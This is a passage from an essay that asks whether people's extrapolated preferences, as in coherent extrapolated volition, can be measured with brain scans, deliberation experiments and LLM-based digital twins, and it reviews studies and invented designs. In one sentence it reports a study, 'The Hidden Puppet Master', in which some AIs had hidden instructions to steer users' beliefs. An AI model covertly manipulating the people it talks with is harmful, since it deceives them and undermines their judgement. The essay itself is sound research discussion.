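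The larger difficulty is that value signals depend on what else is available. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, that respond to the value of looking at a particular target. The neurons' firing depended on the values of the other targets as well. Researchers call the proposed mechanism divisive normalisation, and a simple version is:

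firing rate for an option = *M* × *V* / (*s* + the sum of *V* over all the options)

Here *V* is the value of an option, *M* is the highest possible rate and *s* is a constant. Suppose that *M* is 100 and *s* is 10, and that a diner called Ben, whose preferences are consistent, values onions at 30, pineapple at 20 and mushrooms at 40. His neurons would then fire at these rates per second:

| Toppings on offer | Onions | Pineapple | Mushrooms |
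|---|---|---|---|
| Onions and pineapple | 50 | 33 | |
| All three | 30 | 20 | 40 |

Ben likes onions as much as before, but the signal for them has fallen from 50 to 30 because mushrooms are on the menu. An AI that added up people's firing rates would give less weight to anyone with a longer menu.

The gap between onions and pineapple has also shrunk, from 17 to 10, so random fluctuations in firing are more likely to make Ben pick the topping he likes less. *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie, 2013) shows that normalisation predicts such errors and violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Lukeprog included independence in his list of requirements for the AI and expected cardinal signals in the brain to help meet it. *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, 2013) found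 that both monkeys and people choose in ways that fit the theory.

A defender of the natural unit could reply that the AI should undo the normalisation. The signal for onions is 1.5 times the signal for pineapple in both rows, so anyone who knows the formula can recover how Ben's values compare with one another. But if we double all his values and also double *s*, every firing rate stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from recordings whether he values onions at 30 or at 60, and Wei Dai's problem of how to compare his values with other people's remains unsolved.

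Khaw, Glimcher and Louie, in *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*, point to evidence that value signals also adapt to the rewards someone has recently received. The same pizza could therefore produce different signals in a person who has been eating well and one who has not. *Neural processes mediating contextual influences on human choice behaviour* links a similar adaptation in the human midbrain to the effect of context on choices. Participants whose choices changed more with context also showed more neural adaptation.

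Researchers still disagree about whether divisive normalisation is the right formula. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, found it in a frontal region of monkeys' brains when the animals chose freely. But *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that it does not describe well how people value options whose rewards they learn by experience, and that there is little evidence for it in the brain's main value regions. The same paper accepts that relative coding of value has been found in many species and situations. The objection to a natural unit needs only relative coding, because any relative code makes the signal for one option depend on something besides that option.

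### Wanting, liking and approving

Alexander's worry about "wanting" matches a distinction between wanting and liking that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge drew from animal experiments. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, which gives researchers a way to measure liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. Yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Animals with raised dopamine work harder to get sweet food but show no more pleasure when they eat it.

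Something similar may happen in addiction, when people crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. A smoker might strongly want a cigarette, get hardly any pleasure from it and wish she did not want it. For CEV, that wish matters most. Likewise, Yudkowsky's Fred wants to kill Steve and might enjoy it, but hopes to become someone who does not hate. A scan that measured his wanting and his pleasure perfectly would still miss this hope, which is the reason for leaving the killing out of his volition. People also approve of things they neither want nor enjoy, such as owning up to a mistake.

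Information can weaken the link between reward signals and preferences. *Calorie information and dieting status modulate reward and control activation* reports an experiment in which people viewed pictures of food. Activity in the brain's reward system rose with how much they preferred a food, but this relationship was weaker when the pictures came with calorie counts, for both dieters and non-dieters. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .04), so the finding needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, a decoder trained before people knew the facts would predict their preferences less well afterwards, when an extrapolation would need it.

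None of this rules out a neural measure of approval. Researchers could train a decoder on the judgements people reach after a programme of facts and arguments, instead of on what they buy. In the invented study of artificial people, they could scan participants on the first morning and test whether adding the scans to that morning's answers improves predictions of the vote two days later. An improvement would mean that brain activity contains some information that people can't yet put into words about where their reflection will lead. Brain activity added little to the ratings in the crowdfunding study, so any improvement here would probably be small.

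### How reliable the measurements are

Many claims about brain scans rest on what Russell Poldrack called reverse inference in 2006. Someone sees activity in a region that is active when people want things, and concludes that the person in the scanner wants something. This inference is weaker the more often the region is active for other reasons. Suppose that a region becomes active in 80% of people who want what they are reading about, but also in 40% of those who don't, perhaps because it responds to surprise. Activity then doubles the odds of wanting. If there was a 10% chance that a participant secretly wanted the law that lets owners hurt artificial people, activity while reading about it would raise that chance to 18%, though a newspaper might report the scan as proof of hidden cruelty.

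Decoding avoids some of this problem because researchers check how often the inference is right before relying on it, but the check applies only to the kind of decision they tested. A model that can identify which films people want to watch may classify their horror as wanting when they read about torture.

Researchers can also analyse the same images in many ways, since they must decide how to correct for movement, how much to smooth the data and what counts as significant. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams one dataset to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed it in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, but combining their results revealed a consensus about which regions were active. Researchers studying extrapolated preferences should therefore register their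 whole analysis in advance, or run many reasonable analyses and report them all.

Even with a fixed analysis, a second scan of the same people often gives different results. Researchers measure this with a coefficient that is 1 if the differences between people are identical on both occasions and 0 if the first scan doesn't help predict who will score highly on the second. They usually consider values below 0.4 poor. Elliott and colleagues combined 90 studies and found an average of 0.397, according to *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*. At that level, someone whose response was ten points above average in the first scan would typically be only about four points above average in the second. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* reports values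 from about 0.13 to 0.37 for a task about understanding other people, which participants repeated months later. *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses* notes that reliability was also particularly poor for the amygdala in emotional tasks. A study of reactions to cruelty would probably include such a task.

Shortening the time between scans may not make the measurements much more reliable. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports that the interval between scans, the task's length and its type did not explain the low reliability in Elliott's analysis. In its own data, collected a year apart, brain signals were fairly reliable both when people judged themselves and when they judged others, but the difference between the two signals was not. Subtracting one signal from another removes much of what is stable and keeps the errors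 of both. Some of the change between scans may also have been real, because people's views of themselves can shift in a year.

Brain scans measure group averages much more dependably than differences between individuals. *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence* found that maps of average activity repeated extremely well for every task it examined, while reliability at individual points in the brain ranged from poor to good. A scanner can therefore show quite dependably that people in general respond more to one picture than to another, but not whether Ana responds more strongly than Ben. lukeprog's proposal needs comparisons between individuals because it involves adding up the strengths of their preferences.

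### Claims that a scan can help to test

Imaging could provide evidence about whether a stated value actually motivates the person who states it. Suppose that nearly everyone in a study says that artificial people deserve protection. Some may mean it, and others may say it only because they know it is the decent answer. Researchers could first train a decoder on brain activity recorded during decisions about ordinary charities. They could then scan the participants while they read about an artificial person in pain, and later let them give some of their payment to a group that campaigns for protection. If the decoded response predicts who gives, among people who all made the same statement, that would be evidence that the stated value motivates at least some of them.

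A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. The measurement might be too unreliable to detect the connection, or people might act on the value from principle, without excitement, like someone who returns a lost wallet but would rather have kept it. Offering participants the chance to donate is far cheaper than scanning them, so a scan is worthwhile only if it predicts later behaviour better than their donations do.

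Scans may also help show whether a choice reflects habit. In the experiments reported in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, people leaned towards the kind of option they usually preferred, even before considering the specific options. Two seconds before the options appeared, activity in several brain regions involved in valuation already varied with the strength of this preference. In the study of artificial people, a similar signal might distinguish participants who favour owners' rights regardless of the law from those who respond to its details.

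A prior preference may be more than a habit. Someone who has enjoyed jazz for 20 years has good reason to expect to enjoy the next jazz record, and someone who usually sides with owners may have thought carefully about property. To tell whether a preference is just a habit, researchers would have to check whether participants keep it after learning that they have it and hearing the case against it.

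None of these methods can show how a new argument would change someone's preferences. In Yudkowsky's example of the person about to drink bleach, the AI has a model of the person's mind, corrects one belief in it and runs it again. A decoder doesn't model the person's beliefs, so it has none to correct. It links patterns of brain activity to choices that people make with their current beliefs, and it cannot predict the pattern that would follow from an argument they have never heard. To measure that pattern, researchers have to present the argument, which means running a deliberation experiment in a scanner.

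Such an experiment would also have to be small, because scanning is slow and expensive. With 30 participants, the size of Genevsky's first sample, a percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points, much larger than the five-point difference the invented study was designed to detect.

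## Predicting considered judgements with machine learning

Deliberation experiments are expensive even without a scanner. Researchers can afford to give a few hundred people two days of facts and arguments on a few subjects, whereas almost anyone will answer a question in 30 seconds. Researchers might therefore collect quick answers from many people and considered judgements from a few of them, then train a model to predict the considered judgements they did not collect.

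The simplest prediction uses only arithmetic. Suppose 300 people spend two days considering the law that lets owners hurt artificial people. At the end, 60% of those who first accepted the law still accept it, and 10% of those who first rejected it now accept it. In a quick survey in another city, 50% accept the law. If people there would change their minds at the same rates, 35% would accept it after two days (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%). A machine-learning model makes the same kind of estimate from more information, such as how confident each person was and what similar people concluded.

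### The 2018 study

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, made an early attempt at this. They worked at Oxford University and Ought, a research organisation whose project page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, points out that a single careful judgement could take five hours of research. Part of their motive was AI alignment, since an AI that imitates human decisions had better imitate the careful ones. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks:

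- Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. People had 15 seconds to answer, then 60 more and finally another 180 in which they could revise. They were not allowed to look anything up.
- Claims by American politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web.

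Each answer was a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement was true. Let *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) be person *u*'s answer to question *q* at stage *t*, where *t* is 0 for the fast answer, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. Let *ĥ* be the model's prediction, and *T* the set of question-and-person pairs kept back for testing. The loss function, which measures how badly a model does, is the mean squared error on the slow answers:

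loss = (1/|*T*|) × the sum over all (*q*, *u*) in *T* of [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

If someone's slow answer is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.6, that pair adds 0.09 to the sum. The main results were:

| Method | Loss on Fermi questions | Loss on political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained with all the available slow answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
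| Same model, trained with about 3% of them | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone is certain of the true answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

On Fermi questions, the best model reduced the typical error (the square root of the loss) from about 37 percentage points to 31. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers during training, the model kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50%. This gives some support to mixing many quick judgements with a few slow ones. The last row shows that predicting what people will conclude is a different task from finding the truth.

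The best model was seriously limited because it predicted each slow answer from other people's answers to the same question, without using the question's wording or any information about who was answering. It therefore could not predict answers to a question that nobody had answered, and it would have predicted the same answer for Ana and Ben.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unsuitable for the purpose. Fast and slow answers were so similar that there was little change to predict. Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise, partly because half of the participants answered about five questions or fewer per task. The best two thirds of participants may have been equally accurate. The researchers recommended tasks that reward more thought, more answers from each person, and questions without an objectively right answer. Value questions meet the last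 condition, and people's real disagreements about them might give a model more to learn from.

### Three different predictions

Algorithms in 2018 could make little use of a question's wording. Today's language models can read the question, a briefing and a long description of a person, and then answer as that person might. Researchers call such a simulation of a particular individual a digital twin. People who say that a twin can predict someone's preferences might mean any of these:

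- It predicts what the person would answer today.
- It predicts what they would answer after, say, an hour's deliberation.
- It simulates their idealisation, and so shows what they would want if they knew far more and had reflected for years.

Many studies have compared predictions of people's current answers with their real answers. A few have tested predictions of people's answers after a conversation or deliberation. Nobody has validated a simulated idealisation, because there is no final answer to check it against.

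### Predicting today's answers

The best-known digital twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. They then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and repeated it two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from information about them. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview.

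People gave the same answer on both occasions only 79.5% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect a model to be right every time. The last column below divides each accuracy by that figure. The numbers are from the current version of the study, which mainly uses Claude Opus 5.5:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
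| Demographic information | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |

The original version reported a relative accuracy of 85%. A method that treats everyone alike already reaches 75%, as the first row shows, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. The twins with interviews and survey answers close about two thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency. In games played for real money, they predicted people's choices no better than the group average did.

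*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for making digital twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions. When participants repeated some tasks, their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7%. The first twins built from the dataset scored about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several other models on the same tasks and found accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%, or 83% to 88% of the participants' consistency.

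Predicting people's answers on new topics is a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people in that dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on matters such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and compared 164 outcomes with their twins' predictions. Each prediction was scored from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the person's answer. Twins given all the personal data scored 0.748, a model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, one given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random guessing scored 0.629. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' predictions was 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

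Park and colleagues may have got better results because their model was newer, because they used interviews, or because the survey answers their twins received were similar to those the twins had to predict. Questions about artificial people would be new to most participants, so Peng and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for these questions. A population's average answer is easier to predict than individual answers, but the twins' typical error in predicting the average was still about the same as that of a survey of ten people.

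### Predicting answers after a conversation or deliberation

A model can predict a person's current answer from the answers similar people usually give. To predict their considered judgement, it also has to predict how they will respond to new facts and arguments.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested a short version of this kind of prediction. 1,035 people in the US and Britain each discussed a practical question with an AI, such as whether to start investing. Some of the AIs had hidden instructions to steer the participants. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

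The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. But the models' errors were 20 to 22 points, and predicting the average change for everyone would have produced a typical error of about 22, the standard deviation of the real changes. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made little difference. The models also had the advantage of reading what the participants had said, which isn't possible when predicting a future deliberation.

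In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), Wali and Tayyab compared models with the voters who took part in America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas. They gave each model 13 demographic facts about a participant, had it answer as that person, showed it a balanced briefing and had it answer again. Five of the questions concerned supporters of the other party, for instance whether they "don't know enough". On a scale from 0 to 10, hostility changed as follows:

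| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, three models moved at least five times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions but still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47.

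This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The voters spent a weekend with their opponents and may have softened because they came to like them, while the models received only the briefing. But this difference cannot explain another of Wali and Tayyab's results. When they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters in both models they tested became 0.75 points less hostile. Such articles are very unlikely to have that effect on real voters.

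### Too little variety

Simulated people resemble one another more than real people do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) created 640 simulated Koreans and compared them with respondents to national surveys. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of policy options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

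A model's tendency to give nearly everyone the typical answer matters most for claims about small minorities. Suppose that 3% of people would still accept cruelty to artificial people after deliberation. The model might predict that nobody in a simulated sample of 10,000 would accept it, which would seem to confirm that the true figure is below 1%. This mistake would be dangerous under Yudkowsky's bargaining scheme, where a malicious 1% could gain great power.

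Simulated answers vary more like real ones when the model has more information about each person. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers simulated from demographics alone had 70% of the spread of real ones, and adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. Decision models are another approach. They assign a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that the best of these matched the spread of people's economic choices more closely than language models did. The study compared whole populations, so it does not show whether a decision model can predict which individuals will dissent, or what anyone would choose after reflection.

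### Opinions from the training data

When a description of a person doesn't determine how they would answer, the model gives whatever answer its training makes likely. In the Korean study, every simulated person preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. On average, answers based on a longer life story were no more accurate than answers based on four demographic facts. The main model correctly predicted the direction of differences between demographic groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

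The problem could be worse for questions about cruelty. Developers train their models not to endorse it, so a model might predict that nearly everyone would reject the permissive law even if many people would accept it. Researchers can check for this by asking the model for its own answer, without describing a person to it, and testing whether its errors in predicting real people's answers lean toward that answer.

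Some of these errors could be mistaken for better judgement. Given a hypothetical choice about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, a standard example of judging harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% for five of the models they tested. The nearly uniform answer probably comes from the model rather than showing what people would choose if they were more rational, since the twins received no new facts or arguments that could have improved the judgement of the people they represent. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept their inconsistencies or dropped the rule they had broken, so we can't assume that real people would endorse the answer that looks more rational.

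### Arguments that follow the model

A group of simulated people can hold a convincing debate without influencing one another much. Jang and colleagues tested this against a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated participants from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. These read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. In a second version, each simulated participant saw only its own earlier statements. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side, for the two models that came closest to the real panel after the information stage:

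| | At the start | After information | After deliberation | After a monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

In all six models, most simulated participants ended up against construction, although the real panel favoured it. Debates and monologues ended within nine points of each other, so most of the change in opinion did not depend on hearing anyone else's arguments. In a separate test, the researchers showed simulated participants an argument against their position. When the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 81% to 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

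The comparison is limited because the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators, while the simulated groups had three rounds of text. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and richer descriptions of the participants might improve the simulation. But the same pattern appeared on other subjects. On six of seven Korean policy questions, groups ended close together whether they began unanimously on one side, evenly split, or unanimously on the other.

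This failure is especially misleading for anyone testing coherent extrapolated volition. Suppose a researcher simulates people from 50 countries, lets each group deliberate separately and finds that all 50 reach the same conclusion. This would be strong evidence of convergence if the groups were real people who had never met, but simulated groups might agree only because one model wrote every speech. Repeating the test with models from different developers would help only a little, because their training data overlap and they may have the same biases.

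Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments instead. Researchers running a real deliberation experiment could use these debates to look for considerations missing from the briefing, and then have both sides check each one before adding it.

### Why simulated idealisation is harder

Using a digital twin looks a little like the procedure Yudkowsky described for the person about to drink bleach, because researchers can add a fact to the description of a person's situation and ask the model for a new answer. They could also ask what the person would want after fifty years of learning and get an answer immediately.

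For the procedure to work, though, the model must change the answer for the same reason the person would. The articles about pasta show how far a twin can fall short of this. Predicting how answers change over time is also difficult. Zhang and Ma tried to predict people's answers at one stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that changing the date or the events in the instructions usually made little difference to accuracy. If a twin hardly responds to a few months of dramatic events, there is no reason to trust its predictions about fifty years of personal growth.

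To predict considered judgements, a model needs data from people who have deliberated. Predicting today's answers more accurately would not be enough, because someone who is about to change their mind may give the same answer today as someone who never will.

### A study that would validate the predictions

Researchers can start cheaply with existing polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) draws on four large American ones, with 393 to 962 participants each, which recorded opinions before and after deliberation on subjects including chatbots, energy and democratic reform. Models may have read the published results, however, so a convincing test also needs new questions and new people. The following design is invented:

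1. Write 30 new questions about values, for example on artificial people, animals and punishment. Keep them unpublished until the end.
2. Recruit 1,500 people from several countries. Interview them, as Park and colleagues did, and record their quick answers and how confident they are.
3. Choose 1,000 of them at random to spend a day with balanced briefings and mixed discussion groups. The other 500 spend the day on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers again in private.
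4. Let the modellers see the results of 500 people who deliberated, for 20 of the questions. Hold back the other 500 people and the other ten questions.
5. Before the held-out people deliberate, register a prediction of each person's final answer to each held-out question. The model may use the briefing and the person's quick answers, but nothing from the discussions.
6. Ask the held-out people again two weeks later, after they have reread the briefing, to measure how consistent their considered judgements are.

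Holding back both people and questions from the training data is important. In the 2018 study, the same people and questions could appear in both the training and the test data, so the study did not show whether the method works for a new person or a new topic.

The predictions also have to beat simple alternatives, above all the prediction that nobody will change their mind. Suppose 80% of the held-out people keep their first answer, and their considered judgements are 90% consistent on retest. Predicting no change is then right 80% of the time and has a relative accuracy of 89%, although it contains no information about deliberation. The researchers should therefore report a skill score:

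skill = 1 − (the model's squared error / the squared error of the best simple alternative)

A skill score of 0 means that the model does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it is always right. Compared with always predicting 50%, the best model of 2018 had a skill score of 1 − 0.098/0.138 = 0.29 on Fermi questions. The baselines should also include applying the average change to everyone and running a regression on people's first answers and backgrounds.

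A model can predict the average change accurately and still be wrong about individuals, because people's changes may cancel out. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that participants in real deliberations change places relative to one another rather than all shifting together. The researchers should check whether the model predicts who changes and in which direction, whether its answers are as varied as people's, and whether it does equally well in every country. The model should also predict much less change in the control group.

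The researchers could test whether the model responds to reasons by randomly assigning the deliberating groups to two briefings, one of which omits an important fact, such as evidence that artificial people feel pain. If learning this fact lowers real people's acceptance of the permissive law by eight points, the model should have predicted a fall of about that size. If the model predicts the same fall when the fact is left out, its predictions probably reflect its own views.

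Even a model that passed would provide weaker evidence than the experiment it replaces. In the earlier example, where the proxy tracks the full extrapolation with a probability of 0.6, a positive result from a real study raised the probability of the claim from 0.50 to 0.74. If a model predicts the study's result correctly 80% of the time, whichever way it comes out, a positive prediction raises that probability from 0.50 to only 0.64. But once the model exists, each prediction costs almost no money. Researchers could use the model to screen hundreds of claims and briefings, then run real deliberations on those where the answer matters most or the model is least certain.

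## How far the evidence supports claims about full extrapolation

Suppose that in the study of artificial people, two days of facts and arguments lower acceptance of the permissive law from 40% to 28%, and a second team gets the same result in another country. Someone would still have to decide how much this shows about what humanity would want after a full extrapolation.

Researchers can check a proxy for extrapolated preferences only against a somewhat more idealised proxy, in which people knew more or had longer to think. They cannot, like weather forecasters, wait for the actual outcome to find out how good their predictions were.

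### A chain of longer and longer reflection

Researchers can link these checks by comparing shorter periods of reflection with longer ones. They first ask a large group to respond to many claims. They then randomly assign some people to ten minutes with a balanced briefing, others to a weekend of discussion, and a few to a paid year of study. Control groups answer at the same times. If the ten-minute group usually moves in the same direction as the weekend group, ten minutes are a quick substitute for a weekend. Researchers can test the weekend against the year of study in the same way.

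Here are four invented results for acceptance of the permissive law, after subtracting any change in the control groups:

| Pattern | First response | Ten minutes | Weekend | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40% | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| Shrinking changes | 40% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Steady change | 40% | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| Reversal | 40% | 32% | 28% | 37% |

A stable result supports the prediction that more reflection of the same kind would change little, though a different kind might still change a lot. A 40-second delay did not change people's answers to philosophical puzzles, but the weekend in Dallas changed political opinions. The comparison is loose because the topics differed, but it shows why researchers should test a long stage rather than assume it would give the same result as a short one.

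Shrinking changes give the best support for a claim about where opinion would end up. In the table, each change is half the size of the one before. If the halving continued, the remaining changes would add up to two more points, and acceptance would settle at 24%. However, three changes are little evidence of a pattern, and a new argument could break it.

A steady change supports only a claim about direction, because acceptance might stop at 20% or fall to zero. A reversal might occur because people meet the most vivid arguments against the law first and spend the rest of the year finding replies to them. Opinion that has reversed once may do so again, so after a reversal researchers should report that they do not know which way a full extrapolation would go. Three of the four patterns also give the same figure after a weekend, so researchers cannot distinguish them from the weekend result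 alone.

The chain gets surprisingly far when measured in hours of reflection. A weekend contains about 16 hours, roughly 100 times as much as ten minutes, and a year of full-time study contains about 1,800, roughly 100 times as much as a weekend. Fifty years would be only 50 times as much as one year. But a full extrapolation would also give people an advanced AI's knowledge, better reasoning and perhaps a different character. More hours would not provide these, so the last link is a different kind of step from all the links that researchers can test.

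Errors also accumulate along the chain. Suppose a weekend of study and a year of study agree about the direction of change for 80% of claims, a year and a full extrapolation also agree for 80%, and disagreements at the two links are independent. The weekend then gives the right direction for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of claims, where the second term covers claims whose two reversals cancel out. Researchers could measure the first 80%, but they would have to guess the second, whatever results the chain produced.

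The chain also depends on each stage being more ideal than the one before. For example, the Dallas participants had probably forgotten much of the briefing ten months later, so their answers then were not clearly better considered. In a year of study, some people will also drop out, and if they are mostly people who like the permissive law, acceptance will fall without anyone changing their mind. Researchers should at least compare the final answers of those who finish with the same people's earlier answers.

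### Where each method stops

Yudkowsky's scale of distance helps show what each method can reach. It runs from a person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero", through short and medium distance, to preferences the present person could not understand.

| Method | Furthest distance it reaches |
|---|---|
| Surveys of present values, scans of the brain's reward system | Ground zero |
| Showing people their own inconsistencies | Short |
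| Giving people a few facts | Short |
| A weekend of deliberation | Short, perhaps the beginning of medium |
| Informed-opinion estimates | Perhaps the beginning of medium |
| A year of study | Medium |
| Predictive models | As far as the people whose judgements they learned from |

Informed-opinion estimates may support claims about slightly more extrapolation than a weekend of deliberation does, because well-informed people have had years to learn, though it is less certain that their knowledge caused their opinions. A scan during a deliberation experiment could support claims about as much extrapolation as the deliberation itself does, if the scan measured anything reliably enough to be useful.

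Direct evidence can support claims about extrapolated preferences only up to some point in the medium range. At short distance, researchers can explain the extrapolated preference to someone and ask whether they agree with it. At medium distance, they need people who have already had the necessary education. For some subjects nobody has, because it would require experiences that no course can provide, such as growing old among artificial people.

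Yudkowsky wrote that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans are too unreliable at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. He allowed an AI to go much further because he expected it to extrapolate better. A government that acted on a weekend study would be relying on human judgement, so his warning applies to it.

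He could also imagine handing the world over to long-distance wishes that nobody today could understand, but he wanted a comprehensible reason for doing so and would leave the decision to people's medium-distance selves. Researchers can put this question to people who have finished a year of study, asking whether they would defer to a version of themselves they could not understand, and on what subjects. If most would defer about art but not about cruelty, that would be evidence about how much authority long-distance preferences should have, but not about what those preferences are.

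### Different orders, different answers

A chain follows one route through the facts and arguments, and people who take another route may reach different conclusions. Professional philosophers are a good group to test for this path dependence because they have spent years practising the kind of reasoning that an extrapolation is supposed to add.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In the best-known pair, someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle, in one case by flipping a switch that sends it towards one other person, and in the other only by pushing a person into its path. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read about the pushing first. Other pairs compared a drunk driver who killed someone with one who did not, and snatching a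 life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one. Order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

The order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This effect could be serious in an extrapolation, because a principle adopted early may guide hundreds of later judgements. The evidence for it is less consistent, though. Order changed philosophers' acceptance of two of the three principles the researchers had expected it to change. Among non-philosophers, it changed acceptance of only the remaining one.

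The same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, then tried to remove the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They asked similar questions of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before each answer and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Anyone who knew the runaway-vehicle problem could probably guess what was coming next, so experts had a good chance to avoid being swayed.

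The study also tested the effect of wording. In one question, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. A safe programme would save exactly 200, while a risky one would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes, but with the outcomes given as deaths.

Order and wording both substantially affected philosophers, no less than they affected the other academics. The delay did not reduce these effects, and they were no smaller among participants who knew the problems, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on these questions. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that later studies have confirmed that order influences philosophers' judgements.

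These results are strong evidence against assuming that education will stop the order of the cases from affecting people's answers. They are weaker evidence that order would still matter after a full extrapolation, because fifteen seconds is very little time to reflect, and nobody told the philosophers that order had influenced them and asked them to go through the cases again in reverse order. A good extrapolation could do that, but it might still leave some people with two sets of answers and no reason to prefer either.

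### Several equally good idealisations

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there may be no single correct way to reflect. If there were one, path dependence would be only a practical problem. He criticises the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value.

Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons he can't explain to the ordinary Joe, who would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something immensely valuable, or he may have gone wrong while becoming galaxy Joe. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles which of these is true.

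A simpler case is a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist who hears about it might call it brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. Deciding whether an extrapolation should include the novel requires a standard for good reflection. Carlsmith looks for one in three places:

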